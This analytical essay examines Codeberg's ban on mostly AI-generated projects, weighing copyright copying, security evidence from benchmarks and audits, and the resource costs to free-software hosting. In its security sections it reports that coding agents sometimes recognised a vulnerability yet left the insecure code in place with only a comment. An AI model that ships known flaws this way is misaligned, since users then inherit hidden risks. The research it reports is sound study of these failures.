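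The Apache approach addresses copying better than Codeberg's threshold does, because it applies to a single generated function as well as to a whole project. However, it depends on the quality of the scan. Copilot's filter, for example, can block suggestions that match public code, but *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* points out that such a filter may let partial matches through. The filter is also awkward for free-software developers, who often need a tool to reproduce code from the project they are working on.

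Text filters do worst with code that behaves like the original but is written differently. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* found that using another LLM as a judge was the best substitute for running the programs. The judge caught 68% of functional memorisation and wrongly flagged 1% of other cases. Much of what it caught would be lawful to use, so a forge could not reject code just because the judge flagged it.

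### Who carries the risk

Suppose a developer uses AI to generate a photo organiser and uploads it to Codeberg under the MIT licence. The developer doesn't know that one 60-line function closely follows code in a GPL library. A company then builds the organiser into a closed-source product, and the library's author notices.

The developer has published someone else's code without following its licence. Under German law the author can demand that the developer stop, even if the developer acted in good faith, but damages require intent or negligence. It is an open question whether publishing generated code without scanning it is negligent. The developer might rely on an indemnity, or delete the function and generate or write another.

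The company is in a worse position. Its MIT licence doesn't cover those 60 lines, because the developer had no right to license them. The company has to stop distributing the function, replace it or comply with the GPL, and it may already have shipped thousands of copies. It can try to recover its losses from the developer, but the MIT licence disclaims liability, and a hobbyist may have little money.

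Codeberg's risk is much smaller. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for what users store until it knows about specific illegal content, and it stays protected if it then acts quickly to remove that content. The Act imposes no general duty to search for infringements. A vague suspicion that generated projects contain copied code does not end this protection. A notice generally has to be precise enough for the host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, and an allegation that a function resembles part of a GPL library may not meet that standard. A court could still order Codeberg to remove a project.

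The EU's stricter copyright rules for large upload platforms such as YouTube expressly exclude platforms for developing and sharing open-source software. US law also favours hosts. According to GitHub's *Developer policy update*, the Supreme Court refused in *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026) to make service providers automatically liable for their users' infringements. Liability requires evidence that the provider intended to encourage the infringement or to contribute materially to it.

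Codeberg therefore doesn't need the ban to protect itself from copyright claims. Handling complaints takes volunteers' time, but copied code leads to complaints only when someone recognises it. Often nobody will recognise generated copies, which is one reason they are troubling. The people with the most to lose are those who reuse a Codeberg project's code in good faith because it carries a free licence. Under a rule for their benefit, Codeberg would ask uploaders to say which parts a model wrote and whether anyone had scanned those parts for copied code, even in mostly handwritten projects.

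## Whether mostly AI-generated software is less secure

People who reuse a project's code take on its security flaws as well as its licensing problems. Codeberg's second reason for the ban is that mostly AI-generated projects have few safeguards against harmful code. How well the evidence supports this depends on what "harmful" means, because malware, accidental vulnerabilities and bad dependencies get into a project in different ways.

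### What "harmful code" probably means

Comparable rules on other forges target malware. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, for example by delivering malicious programs. *Legally compliant use*, from the German public administration's forge openCode, bans viruses and other programs that could damage software or hardware. Item 5 of § 2 (1), which the clause cites for harmful code, is probably a similar rule. It can hardly forbid all vulnerabilities, since almost every large program has some.

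But malware alone doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. Someone who writes a password stealer knows what it does, and no safeguard within the project would stop them from publishing it. Safeguards are useful against harm that a developer might miss. An LLM can leave a vulnerability in code that appears to work, or add a harmful dependency (a package of other people's code that the program relies on). The package may be old and have known flaws, or the LLM may have invented its name. A program that depends on a nonexistent package normally won't build, but an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it.

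The clause therefore most plausibly extends a rule against malware to unintentionally harmful flaws and dependencies. It adds little protection against deliberate malware, because an attacker who ignores the older rule has no reason to obey the new one.

### Code that works but fails an attack

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be easy to attack. A document importer, for instance, may open ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. Several recent benchmarks therefore test both whether each solution works and whether a known attack on it succeeds.

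*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced one of these benchmarks, SusVibes, which has 186 tasks in Python projects. More than 70% of the agents' working solutions had exploitable vulnerabilities, and prompting the agents about security did not adequately fix the problem.

Newer models also did badly on a broader test. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks in seven programming languages, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they removed the function, file or larger part of the program that had contained the flaw, then had the agents rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Claude Fable 5 did best, but only 25.1% of its solutions both worked and resisted the attack. Kimi-K3 came last with 16.4%.

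The researchers then repeated the test on four of the agents, with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. These are the results from October 2026:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
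| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes one of these models, took part in the study, and its model drafted the task descriptions. The model ranked in the middle, so there is no obvious sign that this involvement helped it.

A one-sentence reminder greatly reduced failures for three of the four models. Many of their failures therefore came from an omission in the user's request rather than from a lack of ability. Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol failed more than half of the tasks.

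These percentages don't measure how much generated code is insecure in general. Wu and colleagues chose places where a project's own developers had already left a serious flaw, so the original code would have failed every security test. Ordinary code has fewer places where such flaws are easy to introduce. The tests also bias the results toward making code look safer, because they try only known attacks and a solution that passes may have other flaws.

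The results depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Across the six models, 34.3% of solutions were working and secure when the risk was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, compared with 0.7% when the risk was revealing private information. A careful programmer routinely checks the length of a list, but deciding who may see which data requires knowing what the program is for, and the descriptions didn't include that.

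Kimi-K3's attempt at an import feature shows how such a flaw escapes notice. The model was asked to read each file in an archive as YAML, a common text format for settings. It wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project and ran 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 functional tests, but it used the YAML library's default reader, which lets an uploaded file determine which classes the program loads, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe reader instead, a one-word difference that nobody using the feature would notice.

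For every model, the share of working and secure solutions stayed level or rose when the agent rebuilt a large part of a program instead of filling in a function. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent working inside existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and so recreates the original flaw.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) provides strong evidence for this kind of copying. The researchers gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a repository, one with secure code nearby and one with insecure code. On 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower in the insecure version. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the test, were affected too. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated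 ones. Insecure applications nearby reduced the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by 3.4% on average, compared with no applications nearby. Warning the agents about existing code weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Both results fit poorly with the AI clause, which excludes programs that a model wrote from scratch but permits generated patches to mostly handwritten projects, where an agent has more existing flaws to copy.

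### Vibe-coded applications on the open internet

Benchmark tasks are artificial, so it helps to look at finished software. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 public GitHub projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds websites from a chat. They included a project only if AI had made at least 90% of its commits and written at least 90% of its lines, so by that measure all of them would break Codeberg's rule.

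Only about 11% of the projects were running on the public internet, nearly all of them as web applications. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 of those and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of which they rated high or critical. They found at least one in 91% of the applications, and the typical vulnerable application had six.

The most common problem, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. In 54%, an attacker could get the program to treat typed-in text as a command or as part of a web page. About half had faulty logins.

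One of the logins had a fault that a reviewer could have found by typing a wrong password. The code looked up a user by email address and let them in without checking the password. According to a comment in the code, a check was to be added once the database had a column for passwords, and for now the code would "just log them in". Nobody added the check before the application went online, so anyone who knew a user's email address could enter that person's account.

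More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) arose because the agent didn't apply security rules that the user hadn't stated, such as checking permissions on the server. Only 13 vulnerabilities came from invented code. Most invented code causes a visible failure, so developers fix it before release. In one of the 13, the agent called an encryption function that doesn't exist, but the program caught the resulting error and carried on, storing secrets without effective encryption.

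Supply-chain failures made up another 6% of the vulnerabilities, but the category includes exposed passwords and keys as well as outdated dependencies. This gives some support to concerns about unsafe dependencies, but very little to concerns about invented packages.

### The open databases behind Lovable sites

The best-documented flaw of this kind affected the databases behind sites that Lovable had generated. It is listed as CVE-2025-48757, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Deng and colleagues, the databases had insufficient row-level security, and attackers could reach any user's data without logging in.

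Row-level security is a set of database rules that determine which records each person may read or change. It is essential when a website's code runs in the visitor's browser and queries the database directly, because there is no server in between to refuse a request. Without it, a page that requests only the visitor's own orders still looks right on the screen, but an attacker can remove that restriction from the request and receive everybody's orders.

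A reviewer would have listed the tables that held personal data, checked that each had a rule, and then tried to read the tables while logged out and to open one user's record while logged in as another. These checks don't require reading the whole program, but they do require knowing that the rules exist, which someone building a first website by chatting with an AI may well not know.

The flaw also shows that a popular generator can repeat the same mistake on many sites, so an attacker who learns to exploit one site can try the others. Handwritten projects share this risk to a lesser degree, because two amateurs who write their own websites will probably make different mistakes.

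### How human programmers compare

Deng's audit found that vibe-coded applications are often insecure, but it had no handwritten applications for comparison. The researchers cite OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, which found broken access control in 3.74% of applications. They warn against comparing that directly with their 64%, because the two figures come from different kinds of software and different methods. The same process of four AI audits followed by expert checks would probably also find plenty of flaws in handwritten hobby projects, which are the projects that matter for Codeberg's argument.

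*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between 787,562 functions from open-source projects and new versions that models wrote from the short comments describing them. Automatic tools searched both versions for suspicious patterns. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security problems, and more severe ones. In C, the human versions had more of the severe memory errors.

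The results have several limits. The models were from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are well behind the agents of late 2026. A suspicious pattern isn't always a real vulnerability. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, which may explain part of their advantage in C. Most importantly, the human functions came from published projects, where other people may have reviewed and corrected them, while the AI functions were raw output. The researchers also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they chose because it was prone to problems. About a third of the tasks produced security findings, but that rate wouldn't carry over to ordinary tasks.

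*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) avoids some of this imbalance by comparing similar human code with code that AI probably wrote and developers had accepted into real projects. The two kinds of code had similar structures, and the differences in security depended on the programming language. The comparison is weakened because nobody can be sure which code an AI wrote.

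Schreiber and Tippe (2025) also report milder results in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They collected 7,703 files on GitHub that credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. Only 9% of Deng's applications had no confirmed flaw, but the two results are compatible because an application can contain many files, and a flaw in any one of them counts as a flaw in the application. Schreiber and Tippe also found that developers had used AI for documentation in 39% of the files, which seldom creates a vulnerability.

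There is fairly good evidence that AI-generated Python and Java code is less secure, at least for older models and unreviewed output. This evidence doesn't show that code in general is less secure because a model wrote it.

### LLMs as bug finders

The same tools can also make software safer, as SourceHut and Torvalds acknowledge. In Deng's audit, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each examined all 200 applications twice, with different sets of security instructions, and filed 11,150 reports in total. Removing duplicates and flaws that no AI had introduced left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to confirm each one and kept 1,287, of which human experts accepted 1,186.

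The experts thus rejected only about 8% of what reached them. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the audit's results and found nothing that it had missed. The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws listed for Juice Shop, a practice application.

This took about 14 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and under 40 minutes of computing time per application. Codeberg could hardly do this for every repository it hosts, but a developer could do it for one. The filtering was essential because without it, a maintainer would have received more than nine reports for every confirmed vulnerability.

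Using a second model may also help. In tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models produced a working and secure solution for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. The models miss different flaws, so one can catch some of those another leaves in the code.

### The tool or the missing review

Codeberg's rule depends on who wrote the code, but most of this evidence can't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of a lack of human review. Half of the projects that Deng and colleagues collected went from first commit to last in little more than eight days, which leaves hardly any time for review. The benchmarks exclude human review by design. A clean test would compare handwritten and generated projects, with and without careful human review, but none of these studies did that.

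However, Deng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the flaw and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short, non-expert request, GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. This fell to 11.0% when the request added that the code should be ready for production, and to 11.9% with a set of reusable security instructions.

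Changing the model had a less consistent effect. The weaker GPT-5.6-Luna reintroduced the flaw in 39.5% of runs, but the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than Terra. Depending on the prompt, Terra was among the safest or the most dangerous models in the experiment. A detailed technical request made it much worse, at 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the request more literally and used less judgement.

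Checking code after writing it appears to work better than a general request to be careful. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In Deng's experiment, adding to the original request an instruction to review the changes lowered the rate only from 25.7% to 23.8%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different, but it fits another of Deng's findings. In about a fifth of the runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent had acknowledged the risk and left the insecure code in place, often with a warning or a comment, so someone still has to read the warning and insist on a fix.

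This evidence suggests that careful use and review make a large difference to security, possibly larger than the choice of model. A developer who reads every line and tests the access rules does much of the checking that the vibe-coded applications lacked. Under the clause, that checking doesn't make a mostly AI-generated project acceptable, while a handwritten project is allowed even if only its author has ever looked at it.

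Codeberg could reply that authorship is a reasonable sign of how much attention the code received. A person who types a function has to think about it at least once, while a generated function may reach the repository before anyone has read it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues which found that developers trusted generated code too much, skipped critical review and rated it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. A developer's assurance that they have reviewed the code may therefore be less reliable when an AI wrote it.

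That is a fair reason to treat generated projects with suspicion, but a weaker reason to exclude them, because a suspicious host could instead ask who reviewed the code and how.

### Who is harmed by code that nobody runs

In its blog post, Codeberg objects to "generated single-use software that no one else will ever look at". If that description is right, the complaint that these projects are insecure is weaker, because a vulnerability does no damage until somebody runs the program, and most of the projects would endanger nobody except perhaps their own developers.

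Live websites are different, because their flaws can leak the personal data of visitors who have never heard of Codeberg. But removing a repository doesn't take down the website that runs its code, and it makes the flaws harder to find, both for attackers and for people who might report them. The Lovable databases would have been just as exposed if no forge had hosted the sites' code.

Hosting does matter when the repository itself contains private data. In one of Deng's cases, an agent wrote a feature that saved database backups as files and relied on the user to keep them out of Git. The user uploaded them to a public repository, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The forge is then publishing the harmful material, so removing it helps, although copies may survive elsewhere. Codeberg would have the same reason to act if a person had written the backup feature by hand.

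The risk grows when other people install a project. A server program that accepts connections from the internet gives attackers more ways in than a tool that renames photos on its owner's computer, and a flaw in it can expose the data of everyone who uses that server. A flaw in a library can affect every program that depends on it. Users remain at risk until someone fixes the flaw and publishes an update, so an abandoned project is more dangerous than its code alone would suggest. Codeberg believes that generated code is mostly unmaintained. If so, that is a better security argument than the one in the clause, but it applies equally to the many abandoned handwritten projects.

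Code can also spread without anyone installing it. A developer may copy an insecure function into another project, and results from Sun and colleagues suggest that agents working there will use it as a pattern for new code. AI companies may also train models on the insecure code. Security experts who examined failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had sometimes reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. An obscure repository on Codeberg probably adds very little to this problem, and insecure handwritten code spreads in the same way.

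## Whether generated projects harm the free-software commons

Codeberg's third reason for the ban is its belief that mostly generated projects use up what free-software developers share. This reason appears only in the association's blog post and would apply even to generated code that is original and secure.

Code can't run out, because copying a program doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. But donors pay for a limited amount of storage and machine time, and volunteers have limited hours for reviewing and maintaining code. Contributors can also lose trust in each other.

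### The price of a drive

Codeberg gives a price for only one piece of hardware, a type of drive that it bought for €700 "only some years ago". The same type now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock, which Codeberg blames on the training and deployment of LLMs. Codeberg doesn't name the drive or the year it bought it, so outsiders can't check the comparison, but SourceHut also reports soaring hardware costs and blames AI.

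A €3,700 drive is a large expense for an association of Codeberg's size. When Codeberg announced its 2026 budget, it had 1,691 paying members, and membership normally starts at €24 a year, according to Laoutaris (2025), in *Codeberg*. If every member paid exactly that, fees would bring in about €40,600 a year. One drive would take 9% of this, compared with less than 2% at the old price. Actual income differs because some members pay a reduced rate, others pay more, and Codeberg also receives donations. On the donation platform Liberapay, it has listed an income of €462.76 a week from 238 patrons. At that rate, a drive takes eight weeks of Liberapay donations, up from a week and a half at the old price.

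Codeberg doesn't buy many drives, though. Its late-2025 newsletter mentions two new 8 TB drives, and Codeberg gets some of its servers as donations.

Higher drive prices make wasted storage more expensive, though the ban can't lower those prices. They also affect small hosts more than large ones if, as Codeberg says, only the largest cloud companies have reliable supply agreements. That gives Codeberg a stronger reason than GitHub to ration its space, whether the files come from a model or a person.

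### Crawlers

AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Codeberg complains that they load every filtered view of an issue tracker and every file at each point in a project's history, even where the file hasn't changed. A project with 500 files and 2,000 commits could have up to a million of these file pages. The forge builds each one on request by running Git and querying a database. Cloning the repository provides the same files and history in a single download.

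Codeberg published no request counts with this complaint. In an earlier social media post, it said it had blocked several large ranges of internet addresses during one wave of crawling but could not identify who was behind it. Crawlers may not explain every slowdown. In late 2025, the performance of Codeberg's database cluster dropped suddenly every few days, and its administrators were still looking for the cause.

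Kernel.org, the Linux kernel's official host, has published better figures. During one bad week, its administrator, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, counted about 40,000 requests a minute across the project's Git servers. According to Linuxiac's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores (16% to 18%) were always busy turning commits into web pages for crawlers. In September, Willison (2026) quoted the administrator as saying that this took more processor time than all legitimate access combined.

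Kernel.org gets crawler traffic even though most of the kernel's code is handwritten, so a forge with no generated projects would still attract crawlers. Removing projects with very long histories would leave fewer pages to request, but nobody has shown that crawlers would then make fewer requests. They might spend longer on the remaining pages.

Defences work better, though not perfectly. Codeberg and kernel.org both use Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before loading a page. Anubis blocks about two thirds of the requests for commit pages at kernel.org, but some crawlers solve the puzzle. Codeberg's own limits and blocks also hinder legitimate users.

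Crawlers harm the commons, and they may drive developers away from small hosts. In *Thank you, AI* (2026), a developer describes giving up a self-hosted Git server rather than fighting crawlers in their spare time. The main copies of the developer's repositories are now on GitLab and GitHub.

### Storage and machine time

The ban could directly affect the load from what Codeberg calls "ghost projects". Codeberg says these projects can use as much storage and CI/CD as large communities, and that some seem to support more platforms than they have users.

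Suppose one person's AI agent pushes 40 changes a day, and after each one the forge builds and tests the program on six platforms, at ten minutes per platform. That takes 40 hours of machine time every day. A team that pushes 20 changes a day and tests on two platforms, also at ten minutes each, needs less than seven hours.

Codeberg has little spare computing capacity. In late 2025 it was considering running CI/CD on old servers only while the sun shone on its solar panels, for four to eight hours a day. The agent in the example would need five to ten of those servers to itself. Codeberg also asked for broken Apple laptops to turn into build machines.

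SourceHut makes much the same complaint about vibe-coded projects and adds that the load can lead to outages. Two hosts describing the same pattern is some evidence that it is real, but both dislike generative AI, and neither has named a project or given any figures.

Nobody appears to have published what share of any forge's load comes from generated projects. Codeberg gives no figure in its post, its late-2025 newsletter or its budget announcement. Without one, it is impossible to say whether the ban will save Codeberg a few euros or the price of several new drives.

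Codeberg could publish a list of the 100 projects that use the most storage and CI/CD, with the number of contributors to each. This would show whether lone developers really dominate, and moderators could then check by hand how many of those projects were mostly generated. Codeberg wouldn't have to identify every generated project, and it must have some data on individual projects, or it couldn't compare ghost projects with large communities.

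Ordinary generated projects probably add little to Codeberg's storage costs. An account that fills its standard storage allowance uses about 2.4 GB. If the €3,700 drive holds 8 TB, like those Codeberg bought in 2025, that space costs about €1.10, or less than €3.50 if Codeberg keeps three copies. These figures exclude electricity, backups and staff time, but a small generated script costs almost nothing to store. Any large saving has to come from a few very large projects.

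An abandoned project stops using CI/CD unless its builds run on a schedule, but its release files take up storage until somebody deletes them. Refusing a resource-heavy project at the start therefore saves both machine time and storage, while deleting it after its developer has abandoned it mostly saves storage.

### Reviewers' time and trust

Volunteers' time may be scarcer than disk space. QGIS, a free mapping program with a larger budget than most projects, planned to spend €40,000 in 2026 on reviewing pull requests and maintaining its GitHub presence, twice what it set aside for servers and other infrastructure. The figure isn't specific to AI, but it gives a rough idea of what review costs when a project pays for it.

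Codeberg doesn't say how much time generated contributions take up, but individual projects provide better evidence. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were "AI slop" (Koren, Békés and colleagues, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, 2026). Volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

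Godot has the same difficulty with pull requests, but the Godot Foundation admits that it was short of reviewers before AI and had managed to ignore the problem. It considers part of the backlog healthy, because it shows that people want to contribute and that maintainers are cautious about new features. Generated contributions made the shortage worse, but Godot would need more reviewers even without them.

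Refusing generated repositories would barely reduce this work, because contributors usually edit their own copy of a project and open a pull request from there. If the original is mostly handwritten, the copy is too, so the AI clause allows the copy even if a model wrote every line of the edit. Codeberg says in its informal guidelines that people who send LLM contributions against a project's own rules may no longer be welcome. Enforcing that guideline would help maintainers much more, but the AI clause doesn't mention it.

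The ban might still help indirectly if people who generate most of their code stay away from Codeberg and send fewer pull requests to its projects. There are no figures on this yet.

The ban could increase or reduce trust. People may have more confidence in a project if they know its host rejects mostly generated code. But Codeberg doesn't plan to put much effort into scanning for such code, and its rule gives developers a new reason to hide their use of AI. If more developers hide it, reviewers will become more suspicious, and more people who wrote their own code will face false accusations.

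### An economic model of the commons

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* is the most direct attempt to work out how LLMs affect free software as a whole. Economists Koren and colleagues modelled how developers decide whether to write and share programs.

In the model, a developer puts effort into writing a program without knowing how good it will be, and decides whether to share it once it is finished. Sharing takes more work, because somebody has to package, document and maintain the program. Each user brings the developer a reward, such as a better reputation, a job offer or a customer for a paid version, so only programs good enough to attract enough users are worth sharing. Shared programs also make new ones easier to write, so growth or decline in the number of shared programs reinforces itself.

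Vibe coding lets users have an AI agent work with a program for them instead of doing so directly. The agent makes the program more useful, but these users never read the documentation or report bugs, so the developer gets nothing from them. If agents handle 70% of use, the developer's average reward per user falls by 70%.

Koren and colleagues compare a short run, in which only developers use AI, with a long run in which users do too. Their formulas and preferred values give these changes when AI handles 70% of use:

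| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | +16% | −74% |
| Programs shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared programs | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The short-run result is a little like what Codeberg complains about. Developers write more programs but share no more than before, so more programs end up with no users. Koren and colleagues connect this to generated code that people publish but nobody else uses.

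In this example, the long-run decline is severe because AI reduces the cost of writing a program by only about 12%, while the reward falls by 70%. Developers would keep writing as many programs as before only if the reward fell by no more than about 11%.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The number of shared programs is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of sharing, and the model keeps that cost fixed. But AI agents can also write documentation and fix bugs. If this reduced the cost of sharing by 70% as well, developers would share as many programs as before, although the average quality would fall. The model also leaves out people who publish programs for fun and don't care whether anyone uses them. Its estimate of how easily users switch between programs comes from a study of video games because no direct estimate exists for free software.

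Some evidence supports the basic mechanism. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages, said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, even though the toolkit was more popular than ever. Koren and colleagues also cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Access to ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to it.

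Code contributions moved in the other direction. Daniotti and colleagues, also cited in the paper, studied the commits of 170,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024, and that adopting AI was associated with a 3.6% rise in quarterly code contributions. This is evidence against the claim that programmers stop contributing when they use LLMs. However, a count of contributions doesn't show whether the code improved shared projects or went into new ones that nobody else used. The data also end before coding agents could reliably build whole programs.

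Neither study tests the vicious cycle that Codeberg describes, in which people abandon shared projects because working together has become less rewarding. The studies and the model together make parts of that cycle plausible, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a forge should refuse generated projects. In the model, a maintainer loses income or recognition when people use the maintainer's program through an agent, whether or not those people publish anything. The model doesn't include the cost of hosting.

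Koren and colleagues recommend sharing AI companies' subscription revenue with the developers whose programs the agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians, rather than slowing the adoption of AI. Grants and corporate sponsorship could also help replace the developers' lost reward, which a host's ban doesn't do.

### Lone developers and abandoned projects

Codeberg's complaint about projects without a community could apply to most free software. In the data Koren and colleagues used, only 10.32 million of roughly 125 million GitHub repositories (about 8%) had ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark or like. Among 13.4 million JavaScript repositories, 1.28 million had a star. A repository without stars may still be useful to its owner, but it hasn't attracted much of a community.

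Codeberg's guidelines partly answer this objection. Codeberg expects to tolerate small experiments and custom scripts that would be unlikely to find a community even if a person had written them, so lacking a community is not enough to make a project unwelcome in practice. This answer is less reassuring because the post also dismisses generated single-use software as pollution of the commons, even though a folder-sorting script written by hand is just as single-use.

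Long before LLMs, many developers were already abandoning projects after a few weeks, and Codeberg has not said why an abandoned project is worse if it was generated. It would probably say that a person working by hand seldom leaves much behind, while a person with an AI agent can leave a huge codebase and hundreds of release files. This is an inference, but it is supported by Codeberg's guidelines, which say that projects may be unwelcome if they use far more resources than the people involved could have created by hand.

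That would be a good reply if abandoned generated projects are much larger, but this would have to be measured. Handwritten projects can waste space too, for example if their developers upload videos or build a new release every night. Deleting a gigabyte of either kind frees the same amount of space for the host.

### Small teams with AI

AI may also strengthen the commons by letting small groups build software that once required a company. Ronacher argues that people can use LLMs to take back control from large corporations, and he wants Codeberg to host the free software of the future as well as what its community approves of today. He gives no examples, but field experiments cited by Koren and colleagues found that AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%, even before the current coding agents.

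A volunteer could use that extra capacity to write a free alternative to an expensive program, or to keep an old program working after the other maintainers have left. Neither project needs a large community at the start. If the code is mostly generated, its developer may have to host it on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, instead of Codeberg. That would work against Codeberg's aim of making free software less dependent on large companies.

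Codeberg has not replied to Ronacher. Judging by its blog post, it would probably say that developers who rely on commercial models exchange one kind of dependence for another, since the AI companies set the prices and can withdraw the service. It could add that these companies' demand for hardware makes independent hosting more expensive.

Dependence on a model is a real risk, but the degree of dependence varies. A team that uses a rented model still owns a copy of the finished program and can maintain it with another model, or by hand if somebody understands the code. A team that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computer doesn't depend on an AI company's service, yet the AI clause treats its project the same way. That team may still need expensive hardware and may have no one who can maintain the program without a model. Neither problem uses up Codeberg's storage or its volunteers'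 time.

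## Whether the rule fits the reasons

The AI clause uses a single test, whether a model wrote most of the code, to deal with doubtful licences, insecure software and wasted resources. Codeberg doesn't intend to apply that test strictly. Along with the vote result, it published informal guidelines under which a project's age, community and size matter too.

### The informal guidelines

Codeberg says the rule is unlikely to affect a project that has an active community to maintain it or a significant history from before LLMs. It is also unlikely to affect maintainers who accepted generated contributions from others, knowingly or not, as long as their project doesn't otherwise use LLMs heavily.

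Codeberg discourages some other uses but will probably tolerate them. These are side projects and experiments that need few resources, and custom scripts that would be unlikely to find a community even if a person had written them.

The guidelines also list what may no longer be welcome:

- projects that LLM agents create autonomously
- projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs
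- projects that use far more storage or CI/CD than the people involved could have filled by hand
- projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools that make LLMs easier to use
- users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them

This table shows whether each of Codeberg's three reasons supports its likely response.

| Case | Likely response | Licensing | Security | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
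| Active community | No action | No | If members review the code | Yes |
| Significant history before LLMs | No action | For the older code | Partly | Yes |
| Occasional generated contributions | No action | Partly | If maintainers review them | Yes |
| Small experiments and scripts | Tolerated | No | Mostly, as few people run them | Yes |
| Autonomous agents | May be unwelcome | Yes | If nobody reviews the code | If costly to host |
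| Heavy LLM use | May be unwelcome | Partly | If nobody reviews the code | If costly to host |
| Outsized resource use | May be unwelcome | No | No | Yes |
| Tools tied to LLMs | May be unwelcome | Only if mostly generated | If nobody reviews the code | Weakly |
| Contributions against a project's rules | May be unwelcome | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The clause puts the licensing argument first, but the guidelines fit that argument worst. They best fit the commons argument, which the clause leaves out.

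Suppose AI agents wrote most of a popular chat program over the past year. It has an active community, so Codeberg will probably allow it. But popularity doesn't give the code a copyright owner or remove a function that the model copied from a GPL library. The copied function does more harm in a popular program, because more people build on it. A community helps with security if its members read the code.

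Now suppose a developer generates a 3,000-line backup tool, checks every line for flaws and tests it thoroughly. The tool costs almost nothing to host and its licence is no more doubtful than the chat program's, but the clause still bars it. Under the guidelines, it is unclear whether Codeberg would allow the tool, because it is both a small side project, which Codeberg tolerates, and a project written with heavy LLM use, which may be unwelcome. Codeberg hasn't said which guideline takes priority.

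The guidelines also favour older projects, because a new project cannot have a history from before LLMs and few projects have a community in their first months.

The guidelines go further than the clause in some places. For example, a handwritten library for running language models might count as "heavily tied" to LLMs, even though the clause covers only generated code.

### What "mostly" could mean

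Codeberg could decide whether a project is mostly AI-generated by counting lines, by counting commits or by asking who designed the program. For example, a volunteer might design the database and rules for a village hall's booking system, then write 4,000 lines by hand in 30 commits. An AI agent might add 3,000 lines of screens and tests in 90 commits, because it commits after every small change.

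The project is allowed if authorship is measured by lines, since the agent wrote 43% of them, but banned if it is measured by commits, since the agent made 75% of those. If it is measured by design work, the program is the volunteer's, because she made the decisions the rest depends on.

Both counts can change without any change in who did the work. If the volunteer merges the agent's 90 commits into one, the agent's share of the commits falls to 3%. If she tidies her own code from 4,000 lines to 2,500, the agent's share of the lines rises to 55%, and the project becomes mostly generated by that measure.

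Of the three measures, design work is the closest to what copyright protects, but a moderator can't easily tell from a repository who made the design decisions. None of the measures shows whether the code copies someone else's work, whether anyone reviewed it, or how much it costs to host.

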